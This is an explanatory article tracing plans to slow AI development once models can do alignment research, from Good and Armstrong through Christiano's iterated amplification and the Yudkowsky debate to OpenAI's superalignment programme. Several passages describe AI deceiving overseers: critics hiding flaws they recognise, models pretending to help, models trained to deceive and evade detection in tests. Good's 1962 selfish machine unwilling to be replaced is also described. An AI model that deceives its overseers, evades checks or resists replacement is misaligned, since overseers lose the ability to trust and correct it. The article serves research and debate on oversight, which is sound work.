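# Plans to slow AI development once models can do alignment research: origins and evolution

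## What does it mean to slow AI only once models can do alignment research?

Some people who work on AI safety want development to stay fast until AI systems can do much of the research needed to make stronger systems safe, and then to slow down deliberately. The slowdown would allow more time for that research, most of which the AI systems would do. A short name for the plan is *late slowdown*.

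Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing techniques rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Alignment research looks for methods that would still work on such systems. OpenAI's plan includes training methods for tasks that people find hard to judge, automated searches for bad behaviour, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests detect them. In automated alignment research, AI systems propose the ideas, run the experiments and judge the results, with or without human supervision.

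Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and the pace no longer depends on how fast human researchers can work.

Writers set different thresholds for human-level research ability, meaning the ability to do a skilled researcher's work. OpenAI wrote only of a "roughly human-level" researcher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product, and credits the idea to Leike. A system that does the work of a decent junior colleague could satisfy a loose reading of OpenAI's phrase and still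 fall well short of Carlsmith's standard. People may still check the research of a system that meets his standard, and he uses a separate term, "hand-off", for the stage at which they no longer play a meaningful part in checking it.

A pause temporarily stops some kind of development, while a slowdown only lowers its pace, but authors use the words loosely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) recommends a "pause" in many of the cases he models, by which he means a gap between having a very capable system and deploying it at scale. During that gap, researchers would keep working on the system and might slowly raise its capabilities as they probed it for failures.

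### Three claims that travel together

The plan for a late slowdown contains three claims:

- (a) AI models will be able to do useful alignment research.
- (b) Developers should direct them to do it.
- (c) Development should slow at that point, and not much before.

Only the last of these calls for slowing down, and it does not follow from the other two. A developer can expect models to become good alignment researchers, give them a lot of computing power, and continue at full speed, believing that safety work will keep up. Someone can also welcome AI help with alignment and still want development to slow today.

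Several well-known texts look like statements of the plan but argue only that models will do alignment research and that developers should use them for it. The OpenAI announcement is the clearest example. OpenAI's goal was to build an automated researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts and "iteratively align superintelligence". The company promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured and gave itself four years. The announcement includes no plan to slow the company's other work once the automated researcher exists. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described the same approach more simply as training a roughly human-level alignment researcher, then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence.

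Carlsmith goes further. He thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, wants developers to try very hard, and argues that extra time stays extremely valuable even after they succeed. This supports slowing down once models can do alignment research, but it doesn't say that the slowdown should come "not much before" then. In a later essay, he argues that the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, which he calls capability restraint, should be available whenever it is needed. He even mentions an argument that any pause should come earlier, because AI may spread the means of making biological weapons and so make waiting more dangerous.

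Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* argues most bluntly against slowing down before models can do alignment research. It advises a hypothetical developer, Magma, to scale its capabilities aggressively until AI makes its software research and development about three times faster. During that period, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including getting ready to get safety research from its models. Only afterward might it turn to a different goal.

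Bostrom comes closest to combining the two ideas, slowing AI and using it for alignment research. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he deliberately doesn't define precisely) and then briefly delay full deployment, because safety work should go fastest once researchers have the real system to study and to help them. But the delay applies to deployment, and he says less about the pace of research. Readers therefore can't infer from an author's prediction that AI will help solve alignment whether that author wants a slowdown, or when.

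### Four questions on which versions differ

**What triggers the slowdown?** Redwood's trigger is a measured speed-up in software research. Bostrom's is AGI becoming technically deployable. A slowdown based on Carlsmith's alignment MVP would begin only when models perform at the level of top experts across all alignment research. These points could be years apart or almost simultaneous. A model might triple the pace of programming work long before anyone would trust its judgement on which safety problems matter.

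Carlsmith doubts that a slowdown should be thought of as having a single trigger. He thinks people mislead themselves when they imagine one pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, after which the race resumes as before. He would rather developers had to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability. The standard could change if, for example, an unapproved project were catching up. Under this approach, the slowdown would have no single start date or final end date.

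A single developer can slow down by using up its lead over its nearest rival, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A company eight months ahead can lose at most eight months before it falls behind. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though those still racing would still pose the danger.

Governments could instead make all developers slow together. Carlsmith is more hopeful about doing this through domestic regulation than between rival countries. Under domestic regulation, a company would submit its case for safety to a neutral body before taking the next step, much as aircraft makers must satisfy an aviation regulator. International inspectors might need to see an American system's algorithms to judge whether it was safe, and the US government would expect the Chinese government to get them at once. If a country refused to share its algorithms, outsiders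 could not easily approve its next step.

**For how long?** Bostrom's preferred pauses often last months or a few years. Carlsmith also thinks in years, partly because limits on computing power are easier to enforce than limits on ideas, and new ideas keep reducing the computing power needed. He cites an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. These figures are only a rough guide to how long a pause could hold, because a pause would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, while AI systems doing research could speed it up.

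Carlsmith also gives a rule for when further delay stops being worthwhile. It assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all other causes of death and catastrophe. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which of those losses one counts. He thinks safety research could achieve that reduction each year for years, though perhaps not for decades. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, is more ambitious. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

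A late slowdown is mainly meant to give AI systems time to do alignment research, so it can't be a total shutdown. The people enforcing it have to leave those systems enough computing power to run, and let researchers use models capable enough to be useful.

Other uses of the slowdown would require different rules and a different number of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about the dangers of superintelligence, would use the time to raise human intelligence until enhanced people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most biological routes to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the techniques, apply them, and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work at the speed of a biological brain. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers would remove that last delay, but he thinks the technology is far off without a great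 deal of help from AI.

### The rivals: slow now, or do not slow

Yudkowsky and Soares are also the best-known advocates of stopping now. According to Bostrom's summary of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, because they regard superintelligence built under anything like present conditions as almost certain to kill everyone. They see little point in racing to the stage at which models can do alignment research, because they think people at present levels of intelligence cannot solve alignment and see no safe way to hand the problem to machines.

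People can want to stop without being so sure of the outcome. *Close the gates* (2023) argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI, "not now, perhaps not ever", because people would *probably* lose control of it soon after it began to compete with human intelligence.

The case for not slowing at all rests mostly on the cost of delay, and Bostrom gives it in numbers. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching superintelligence today carries a probability *x* of killing everybody, then launching gives the longer expected life whenever

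(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, he recommends launching as soon as possible where the starting risk is low, and delaying by some years in many cases where it is high. He therefore holds the no-slowdown view only conditionally. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom also openly limits the calculation to people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith accepts the form of the argument but thinks that ignoring future people when the whole future is at stake would be a glaring moral omission. Counting them lets him justify longer delays.

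### Why the timing matters

A model that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also do the same for experiments that make models more capable, since both involve writing code, training systems and interpreting results. So the models the plan relies on for alignment research are likely to arrive at the same time as models that can speed up the AI development it is meant to slow.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI improves people's ability to handle the next system. In his worst case, fast machine labour drives the first loop while safety work is still limited by the pace of a small number of human researchers. Automated alignment research would let safety work run at machine speed too, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to do that research frantically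 in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

Models may also become productive capability researchers before they become trustworthy alignment researchers. Much capability research aims to raise a number, such as a test score, so progress is easy to check. Some alignment research has no such test, and people can judge it only by thinking it through, so it is harder to know whether a model has done it well. If so, a developer that waited for clear proof that a model could be trusted with alignment research would already have let the capability loop run for some time.

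There may be no obvious moment to slow down. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no "buffer" between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. The essay predicts continuous but uneven improvement, with both safety and capability researchers becoming more productive, and suggests that people will probably recognise the arrival of AGI only in retrospect, as they do the start of a recession. If so, a developer that plans to slow down "once models can do alignment research" needs to decide beforehand what evidence would show that they can.

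In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", the range of capability in which AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. He is unsure that people will get to use it at all, and he especially doubts that it would last long. A late slowdown is an attempt to make it last longer.

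## Where did the idea of machines helping to align their successors come from?

An early version of the idea appears in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

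The proviso gives the machine a job that people would now call alignment research. People can ask the machine how to control it instead of working that out beforehand. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already fairly well controlled, so every later version of the idea has had to explain how the machine becomes docile enough to give that advice in the first place.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he wasn't arguing for delay. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote his passage on the intelligence explosion usually leave out both this claim and his condition that the machine be docile.

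Good had been working on the idea for some years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science over to machines once one machine could design a better one. He thought this could lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people would educate a machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He also warned that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, which removes its reason to refuse but leaves people with a larger selfish machine.

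The worry about pace came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener (1960) argued that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. Otherwise criticism arrives too late to matter, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit the wall. A plan for a late slowdown needs both this idea and Good's idea of machines helping with control.

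### Armstrong's chain and Bostrom's race

Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) turned the idea of asking a machine for help into a procedure. Humans seem hopelessly unfit to guide a vastly more intelligent AI, so Armstrong proposed linking them to it through a chain of intermediate intelligences, each somewhat less intelligent than the one above it. At every step of the top AI's growth, that AI and the chain below it check whether it is still trustworthy.

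The top AI predicts what a proposed moral system would lead to, and people judge whether they could accept the result. Armstrong thought this division of work suited human abilities, since people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging consequences once they see them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described the benefit as replacing the hard problem of making AI friendly with the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

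The underlying paper dates from 2007, and a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists the drawbacks of its proposal. Each new layer can improve only as far as its creator can understand it. Supervising every level slows development, as does repeatedly starting over. Armstrong also expected the outcome to fall well short of the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from present human values.

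The chain therefore slows AI development, but only as a by-product of checking. The slowdown begins with the first link, whether or not machines are good researchers by then.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that a developer could take the time to inspect every link of Armstrong's chain. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, which summarises the chapter on collaboration, several projects may be close to building AI at the same time, with large benefits for whoever finishes first. All of them may then sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. A project that stopped for inspections would lose to one that did not, unless it had a long enough lead or its rivals had agreed to wait. Paul Christiano looked for a method that would need neither a lead nor an agreement.

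### Approval in place of values

Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who was at OpenAI by 2018, developed his proposal between 2014 and 2018. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* is a convenient guide to it. Another writer compiled the FAQ, and Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views.

He started with what he called approval-directed agents. For each possible action, such an agent estimates roughly how its overseer would rate the action from 1 to 5 on seeing it, and picks one that would rate highly. It doesn't try to learn everything people value and then pursue it. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of being killed or manipulated. If the agent is slightly wrong about what people want, it will still tend to ask the user what to do, and the user can correct it. An agent that pursued a slightly wrong version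 of human values over the long term might have no reason to accept the correction.

An overseer's rating is useful only if the overseer can tell good actions from ones that merely look good. Christiano therefore wanted to train the agent to also explain its actions, in as much detail as the overseer asked for. The FAQ compares the overseer to a tax auditor, who usually checks nothing but sometimes conducts a random, very thorough audit. Because the penalty for cheating is severe, the agent does best by being honest.

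This works only while the overseer is more capable than the agent, and eventually no human will be. Christiano proposed bootstrapping as a solution. People start with a system so limited that they could recognise anything dangerous it did, for instance because it gets little time to think about each question. Once they trust it, they use copies of it to help them oversee a slightly stronger system, which then helps oversee the next one.

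Small distortions could accumulate over a long series of such steps, so Christiano wanted each system to be *corrigible*, which in the FAQ means roughly that it is aligned and also extremely cautious about whether it is aligned enough. A corrigible assistant checks with its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuition was that corrigibility has a simple core, which people could teach to a powerful system, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to become more so. If he is right, errors shrink from one generation to the next. He accepted that he might be wrong, and said he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole programme.

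### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns bootstrapping into a training method that alternates between two steps. *Amplification* makes a system more capable by giving a human several copies of it to work with. *Distillation* trains a new model to do by itself, and faster, what that team did together.

Suppose that model 0 can count the accidents recorded on one page of a log, but can't handle anything longer. A round then goes like this:

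1. A human receives a ten-page log and splits the question into ten smaller ones, "How many accidents does this page record?", one for each of ten copies of model 0.
2. The copies answer, and the human adds up the ten numbers.
3. The developers repeat this for many logs and train model 1 to give the total straight from a ten-page log.
4. In the next round, the human splits a hundred-page log among ten copies of model 1, and the totals become training material for model 2.

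After *n* rounds the newest model can count 10ⁿ pages, although nobody counted a long log to provide the right answer. Distillation reduces the number of steps. If the developers never trained a new model, a thousand-page log would take 1,000 one-page counts and 111 additions. With model 2, which can count 100 pages, it takes ten counts and one addition.

Errors multiply just as quickly. If a model counts 99 pages in 100 correctly, with errors at random, it gets ten pages all correct about 90% of the time and a hundred pages only about 37% of the time. Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, which combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. The simplest way is to have copies of the model vote. If each copy is right 80% of the time and errs independently, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. Copies of a single model will often make the same mistake,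 though, so a real vote would gain less. He also wanted *security amplification*, which shrinks the set of strange inputs that could make the whole team behave wildly.

In the log example, the trainers only need correct totals. With a model that can plan, they also need to know that it isn't pursuing some other goal. Each new model starts by imitating the team before it, but most of the assurance comes from rewarding the model for actions the team approves of and for answering questions about its own reasoning. The FAQ therefore warns against reading the scheme as pure copying. The team can judge the model's answers because distillation loses some ability. The FAQ compares each round to taking two steps forward and one step back, since model 1 is stronger than model 0 but much weaker than a human with many copies of model 0.

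Much depends on those answers, but the FAQ acknowledges that nobody knew how to make a model describe arbitrary reasoning in terms people could follow. Christiano was then putting most of his effort into this problem. The FAQ also acknowledges that an explanation may not match the reasoning behind an action. It argues only that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn the reward, since false accounts tend to prove inconsistent under audit. That is plausible as long as the audits are good, so each round has to preserve their quality.

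### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the training loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) on five small algorithmic problems. These included finding the shortest path through a network and working out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times.

A simple hand-written program took the human's role, splitting hard questions into easier ones and combining the answers. For example, to find an item's position after 32 shuffles, it could ask where the item is after 16, then ask where another 16 would move it from there. A neural network answered the easier questions and trained on the combined answers, so it could take on harder questions as it improved. The researchers never gave it the correct answers to the hard questions. For comparison, they trained similar networks directly on correct answers.

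The network trained by amplification learned to solve the problems with at most a modest amount of extra training. This supports one part of the scheme by suggesting that a model can progress from easy questions to hard ones without an answer key, and that this need not take a prohibitive amount of training.

But the researchers had picked problems that they already knew how to split up well. The experiments could not show whether someone can split up a research problem the same way, and the small networks had no hidden aims for an overseer to catch.

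### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised both doubts a few months earlier in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (March 2018), which he published with Christiano's replies included in the text. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the scheme. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate and disagreed mainly about how hard they were.

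Yudkowsky argued that a system can be bad even if its parts are good. He borrowed John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English produces replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky imagined a huge bureaucracy of workers who each live for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole picture. The workers would have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that makes no sense without calculus, though none of them could get past algebra in a day. He thought they could do so only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then not affect what the program did.

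This problem doesn't arise in the accident log, because every copy understands what a count is and the human understands the total. Whether it arises in alignment research depends on whether that research is more like counting or calculus.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the claim that aligned parts add up to an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from particular optimisation inside a system, and he wanted to build weak agents that did no such harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that introduced none, and repeat. He agreed that a team of aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation, and that the scheme would then be "back to square one". He attributed the disagreement to different beliefs about how far people can break thinking into parts, and proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

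Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a model. A search tries out possible moves, a network learns to predict what the search would find, and the improved network guides the next search. Yudkowsky answered that this loop works because the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification has no such outside score, he argued, so it can only bring out ability that the original agent would reach by thinking for longer, and some agents stop improving however long they think. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He thought this was good enough, because he expected that even people who each had little time would together eventually reach adequate answers to the questions that matter.

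**Tests can show that a program does what developers asked for, but not that it does nothing else.** Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. If developers ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily test whether it does, but the test won't show whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano's approach attracted Yudkowsky because a perfect imitation of a decent person would avoid the problem, since its work would contain only what that person would have put there. But he feared that this protection would quickly disappear as the imitation became less exact. If a model is only good enough that people can't tell it from a human, its work could contain anything that people can't detect.

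Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped to solve the problem in two steps. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer that can see some of the weaker model's reasoning looks for harmful side effects. The second was a set of techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He wrote that if someone convinced him either step was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

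**The scheme may need an aligned AI before it can produce one.** Yudkowsky expected a machine that could imitate people exactly to be a superintelligence already, because it would need all their abilities as well as its own. The developers would then be using a dangerous, unaligned system to start their alignment scheme. A weaker and safer machine would imitate people less well, which brings back the previous problem. Christiano answered that an imitation could be clumsy without being dangerous. He wanted to ensure that a model that fell short of the human it copied would be less competent but no less aligned.

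**The idea may require too much human work.** In an earlier discussion, Christiano had mentioned training a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and checking them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated that weeding out the dishonest ones might take 14 million samples, each a full day of someone's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work in total. He suspected that each bad predictor might require as much. Christiano thought a small fixed number of samples for each bad predictor might be enough. But by then he had largely given up on the idea for other reasons and put more hope in verifying models and making their reasoning transparent.

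By the end of the exchange, they agreed that nobody should count on perfect imitation or on a million predictors, and that a method that needed a million times the resources of its rivals was useless. They still disagreed about whether people can split hard thinking into pieces that short-lived, limited workers understand, and about whether an overseer can reliably see what a somewhat weaker model is doing. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". Christiano reported steady progress and argued that most of the difficulties would also affect the alternatives, including the more mathematical research that Yudkowsky's side preferred. The toy experiments later that year did not settle either disagreement.

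One reply in the comments uses Good's word "docile", probably by coincidence. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes without giving them that explicit goal, so training may similarly fail to give AI the goals its developers intend. The commenter answered that evolution did nothing to prevent this failure, whereas developers can test for it at each stage with an overseer nearly as smart as the model. The commenter added that the developers' aim is easier than instilling one precise goal and closer to breeding animals for docility, and saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing techniques. Nobody has tried this, so the claim rests on intuition, and Yudkowsky has the opposite intuition.

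### What the scheme implied about pace

Christiano said he wanted people to be able to build AI assistants of any power that only try to help their operators and are *competitive* with unaligned alternatives. To be competitive, an aligned system has to do about as much as an unaligned one for about the same money and computing power. Otherwise, people who care less about safety will build the unaligned one and get ahead.

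Christiano set a stricter standard than Yudkowsky, who said he would start to take a practical interest in a method that cost something like twenty times as much as ordinary AI. Christiano thought even a tenfold "slowdown" was "almost totally doomed". By "slowdown" he meant the extra computing an aligned system would need, not a slower pace of AI development.

Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties such as X-and-only-X would together add two years to a careful team's development time. If Christiano's method worked as he hoped, the careful team would finish at about the same time as other teams, and nobody would have to slow down for alignment.

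This was a choice about where to work, not a preference for speed. He thought competition was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem, because nobody can go slowly while others don't. He saw two ways out. Developers could all agree to build only AI that does what people want, or researchers could remove the trade-off between safety and performance. He worked on the second but took the first seriously, and considered agreements that would hold every developer to the same safety standard, with monitors to enforce it. He thought such agreements would be very hard to verify because inspections can expose the research, a problem that also troubles Carlsmith. He also argued for starting technical work early, because if alignment turned out to be so hard that only drastic policy could help, people would want to know as soon as possible.

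None of this was a plan to slow development once models could do alignment research. The agreements he discussed would require developers to meet a safety standard whether or not models had reached that point. He also doubted that a leading developer would have much time to stop and think, because he expected its rivals' systems to be almost as good. He thought perhaps two years would separate AI with a very significant economic impact from AI that did literally everything.

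His programme does include a form of delegation. In iterated amplification, models oversee the training of later models, and by the end the human's part is very small. But people have already designed the method of supervision, whereas under OpenAI's later plan for an automated alignment researcher, the models would have to find the method themselves.

Christiano came closer to that plan when he considered partial success. He allowed that aligned systems might not be competitive but could still help people in important ways. A system that could do little except prove theorems, but did that better than any human, might help researchers find a different design for safe AI. There would then again be a reason to slow down, because by assumption someone else could build a stronger system that isn't aligned.

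The passage closest to describing a late slowdown is an example in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* of how people might use the finished assistants. Two countries are in an arms race to build AGI. Both know the danger, but neither wants to limit the power of its systems. They use Christiano's method to build systems that stay under their operators' control, and then use those systems to help negotiate an international treaty. In the peace that follows, the basic problems of AI safety "are solved in earnest", and a provably safe AI that can improve itself comes only after that.

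This story has much of the outline of a late slowdown, but the machines' only job in it is diplomacy, and it leaves out who solves the safety problems and how long the work takes. Nor is it a recommendation that developers plan for such a treaty. The FAQ also gives a darker example, in which the country with the stronger AI wins a war and establishes a world government, and counts that as better than extinction because humans are still in control. Christiano endorsed the document as a whole, with small reservations about wording, but that isn't enough to make him an advocate of slowing down at that point.

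## What did OpenAI plan, and did its plan include a slowdown?

Between March 2022 and July 2023, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, publicly set out the plan to have AI find alignment methods. He mostly took the pace of AI development as given. OpenAI's leaders wrote about slowing down during the same period, but the company's published plans did not connect a slowdown to automated alignment research until 2026.

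### A minimal viable product for alignment

In March 2022, Leike proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers aim to build a "minimal viable product" instead of a complete solution to alignment. Carlsmith's term comes from this phrase. The product would only have to be aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

Leike argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that permanently solving alignment may not be one of them. A machine could help without being smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. A future language model might produce a million alignment ideas, and he thought people could pick out a good one more easily than they could invent it. The field also had more ideas than researchers to pursue them. With automation, an organisation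 could do more alignment research by buying more computing power.

The system's narrow job also made it easier to align. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could even withhold some of its knowledge as long as it sometimes gave researchers useful information.

Leike acknowledged that the minimal viable product might speed up AI development more than it sped up alignment, but he thought companies would probably automate machine-learning research anyway once models were good enough. In that case, working on the product would not change the overall rate of progress.

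This answers the objection that the project would make things worse, but it doesn't show that alignment research would finish in time. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that some of that research has to happen in sequence because each insight depends on the last, so adding workers does little to speed it up. If he was right, a developer could still run out of time even with a million automated researchers.

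OpenAI made the idea company policy in August 2022, in *Our approach to alignment research*. The post proposed training models with human feedback, then training models to help people evaluate other models' work, and finally training models to do alignment research. Leike (2022) defended the policy that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The first step he described was perfecting reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He didn't expect this method to work on superintelligence, but he wanted it to work long enough to produce models that would help with the rest of the work.

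### How the parts of the 2023 plan fit together

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a budget and a four-year deadline for its work on the automated researcher. Leike explained the schedule in his AXRP interview. After two years, the team should know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher. After three, in about mid-2026, it should have mostly finished building it. The team would spend the last year using the researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

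Leike expected to automate the work task by task. Some of it was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected the whole industry to automate. The rest was deciding which experiments would improve oversight or help people understand models, and automating that was his team's job. He wanted machines to do 99% or even 99.9% of the total. If the machines' share takes almost no time, automating half the work only doubles each person's output, while automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

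The first technical part of the plan was scalable oversight, which supplies a training signal for work that people can't judge unaided. In a simple version, one model writes code and a second critiques it. People are bad at spotting bugs but fairly good at confirming a bug once someone points it out, so the critique helps developers reward the first model more accurately. They can then use the improved models to help judge harder work. The method deliberately resembles iterated amplification, which Leike counted among the methods his team might try.

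The critic might learn to write criticism that only sounds right. Leike suggested detecting this by planting a subtle flaw in an answer and comparing two copies of the same model. The researchers train one copy to tell the flawed answer from the original and ask the other to write a critique. Suppose the first copy recognises the flawed answer 90% of the time, but the critic mentions the flaw only 60% of the time. The 30-point gap suggests that the model can recognise problems it isn't reporting. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, they don't need an expert who knows the right answer, which is useful in alignment, where the experts disagree.

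The second part was validation, which meant distinguishing a model that is trying to help from one that is only pretending. OpenAI planned automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training, because passing a check is weaker evidence if the model was trained to pass it. He also proposed training two models by different methods and using each method to check the other's model. If the two models gave different answers to the same question about a piece of research, the team would have a reason to look more closely.

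The third part, adversarial testing, would check the first two. Researchers would train a model to deceive them in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. They would then see whether their methods caught it and how much help it needed to evade detection. If it evaded detection easily, the team could not rely on the same methods to decide that its automated researcher was safe to use.

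Leike was less worried than Christiano had been that making a system easier to trust would make it slower or less capable. The automated researcher would work inside OpenAI and would not have to compete with other companies' products, so the team could accept those drawbacks. The only real alternative was to hire more people, and he didn't think OpenAI could do that nearly as fast as it could add automated researchers.

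The first automated researcher would help align its own successor, which would take on a harder version of the problem, and so on, rather than start on superintelligence straight away. In a second interview, with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that nobody knew how to align superintelligence but that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier. OpenAI would consider the team successful only if it convinced the machine-learning and safety communities that it had solved the problem.

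### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). Collin Burns and colleagues asked what happens when a supervisor knows less than the model it supervises. Nobody had a superintelligent model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

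The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Many of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They scored each result by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

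(large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

If the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. A score of zero would mean it did no better than the small model.

The researchers tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confident answers even when they differed from its supervisor's, and GPT-4 recovered nearly 80%. On the preference task, which was the closest to how developers actually trained chatbots, the large models usually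 recovered only about 10%.

A weak supervisor can therefore draw out abilities that it doesn't have, at least on some tasks. But GPT-4 had not learned to predict GPT-2's mistakes in its early training, whereas models do learn to predict human mistakes, because they train on enormous amounts of human writing. A future model might copy its human supervisors' errors much more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. The score also measures only accuracy, so it would not show whether a model that did well would be honest on other questions.

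Other researchers then studied why the effect occurs. In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This helps explain why GPT-4 did better when allowed to rely on its own answers. The result is still far from a theory that predicts how a large model will behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company has no satisfactory theory of this kind and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

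### What OpenAI wrote about pace in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to proposing a late slowdown in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. He wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then develop slowly. An early start would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump, and slow progress afterwards would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment. He thought AI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

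The same post briefly describes the plan to automate alignment research. OpenAI would first use AI to help people evaluate complex models, and later use it to develop better alignment techniques. But Altman didn't connect this plan to the passages on slowing down. Alignment was only one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace. He also thought society might need extra time to adapt, even if the technical problem didn't require it.

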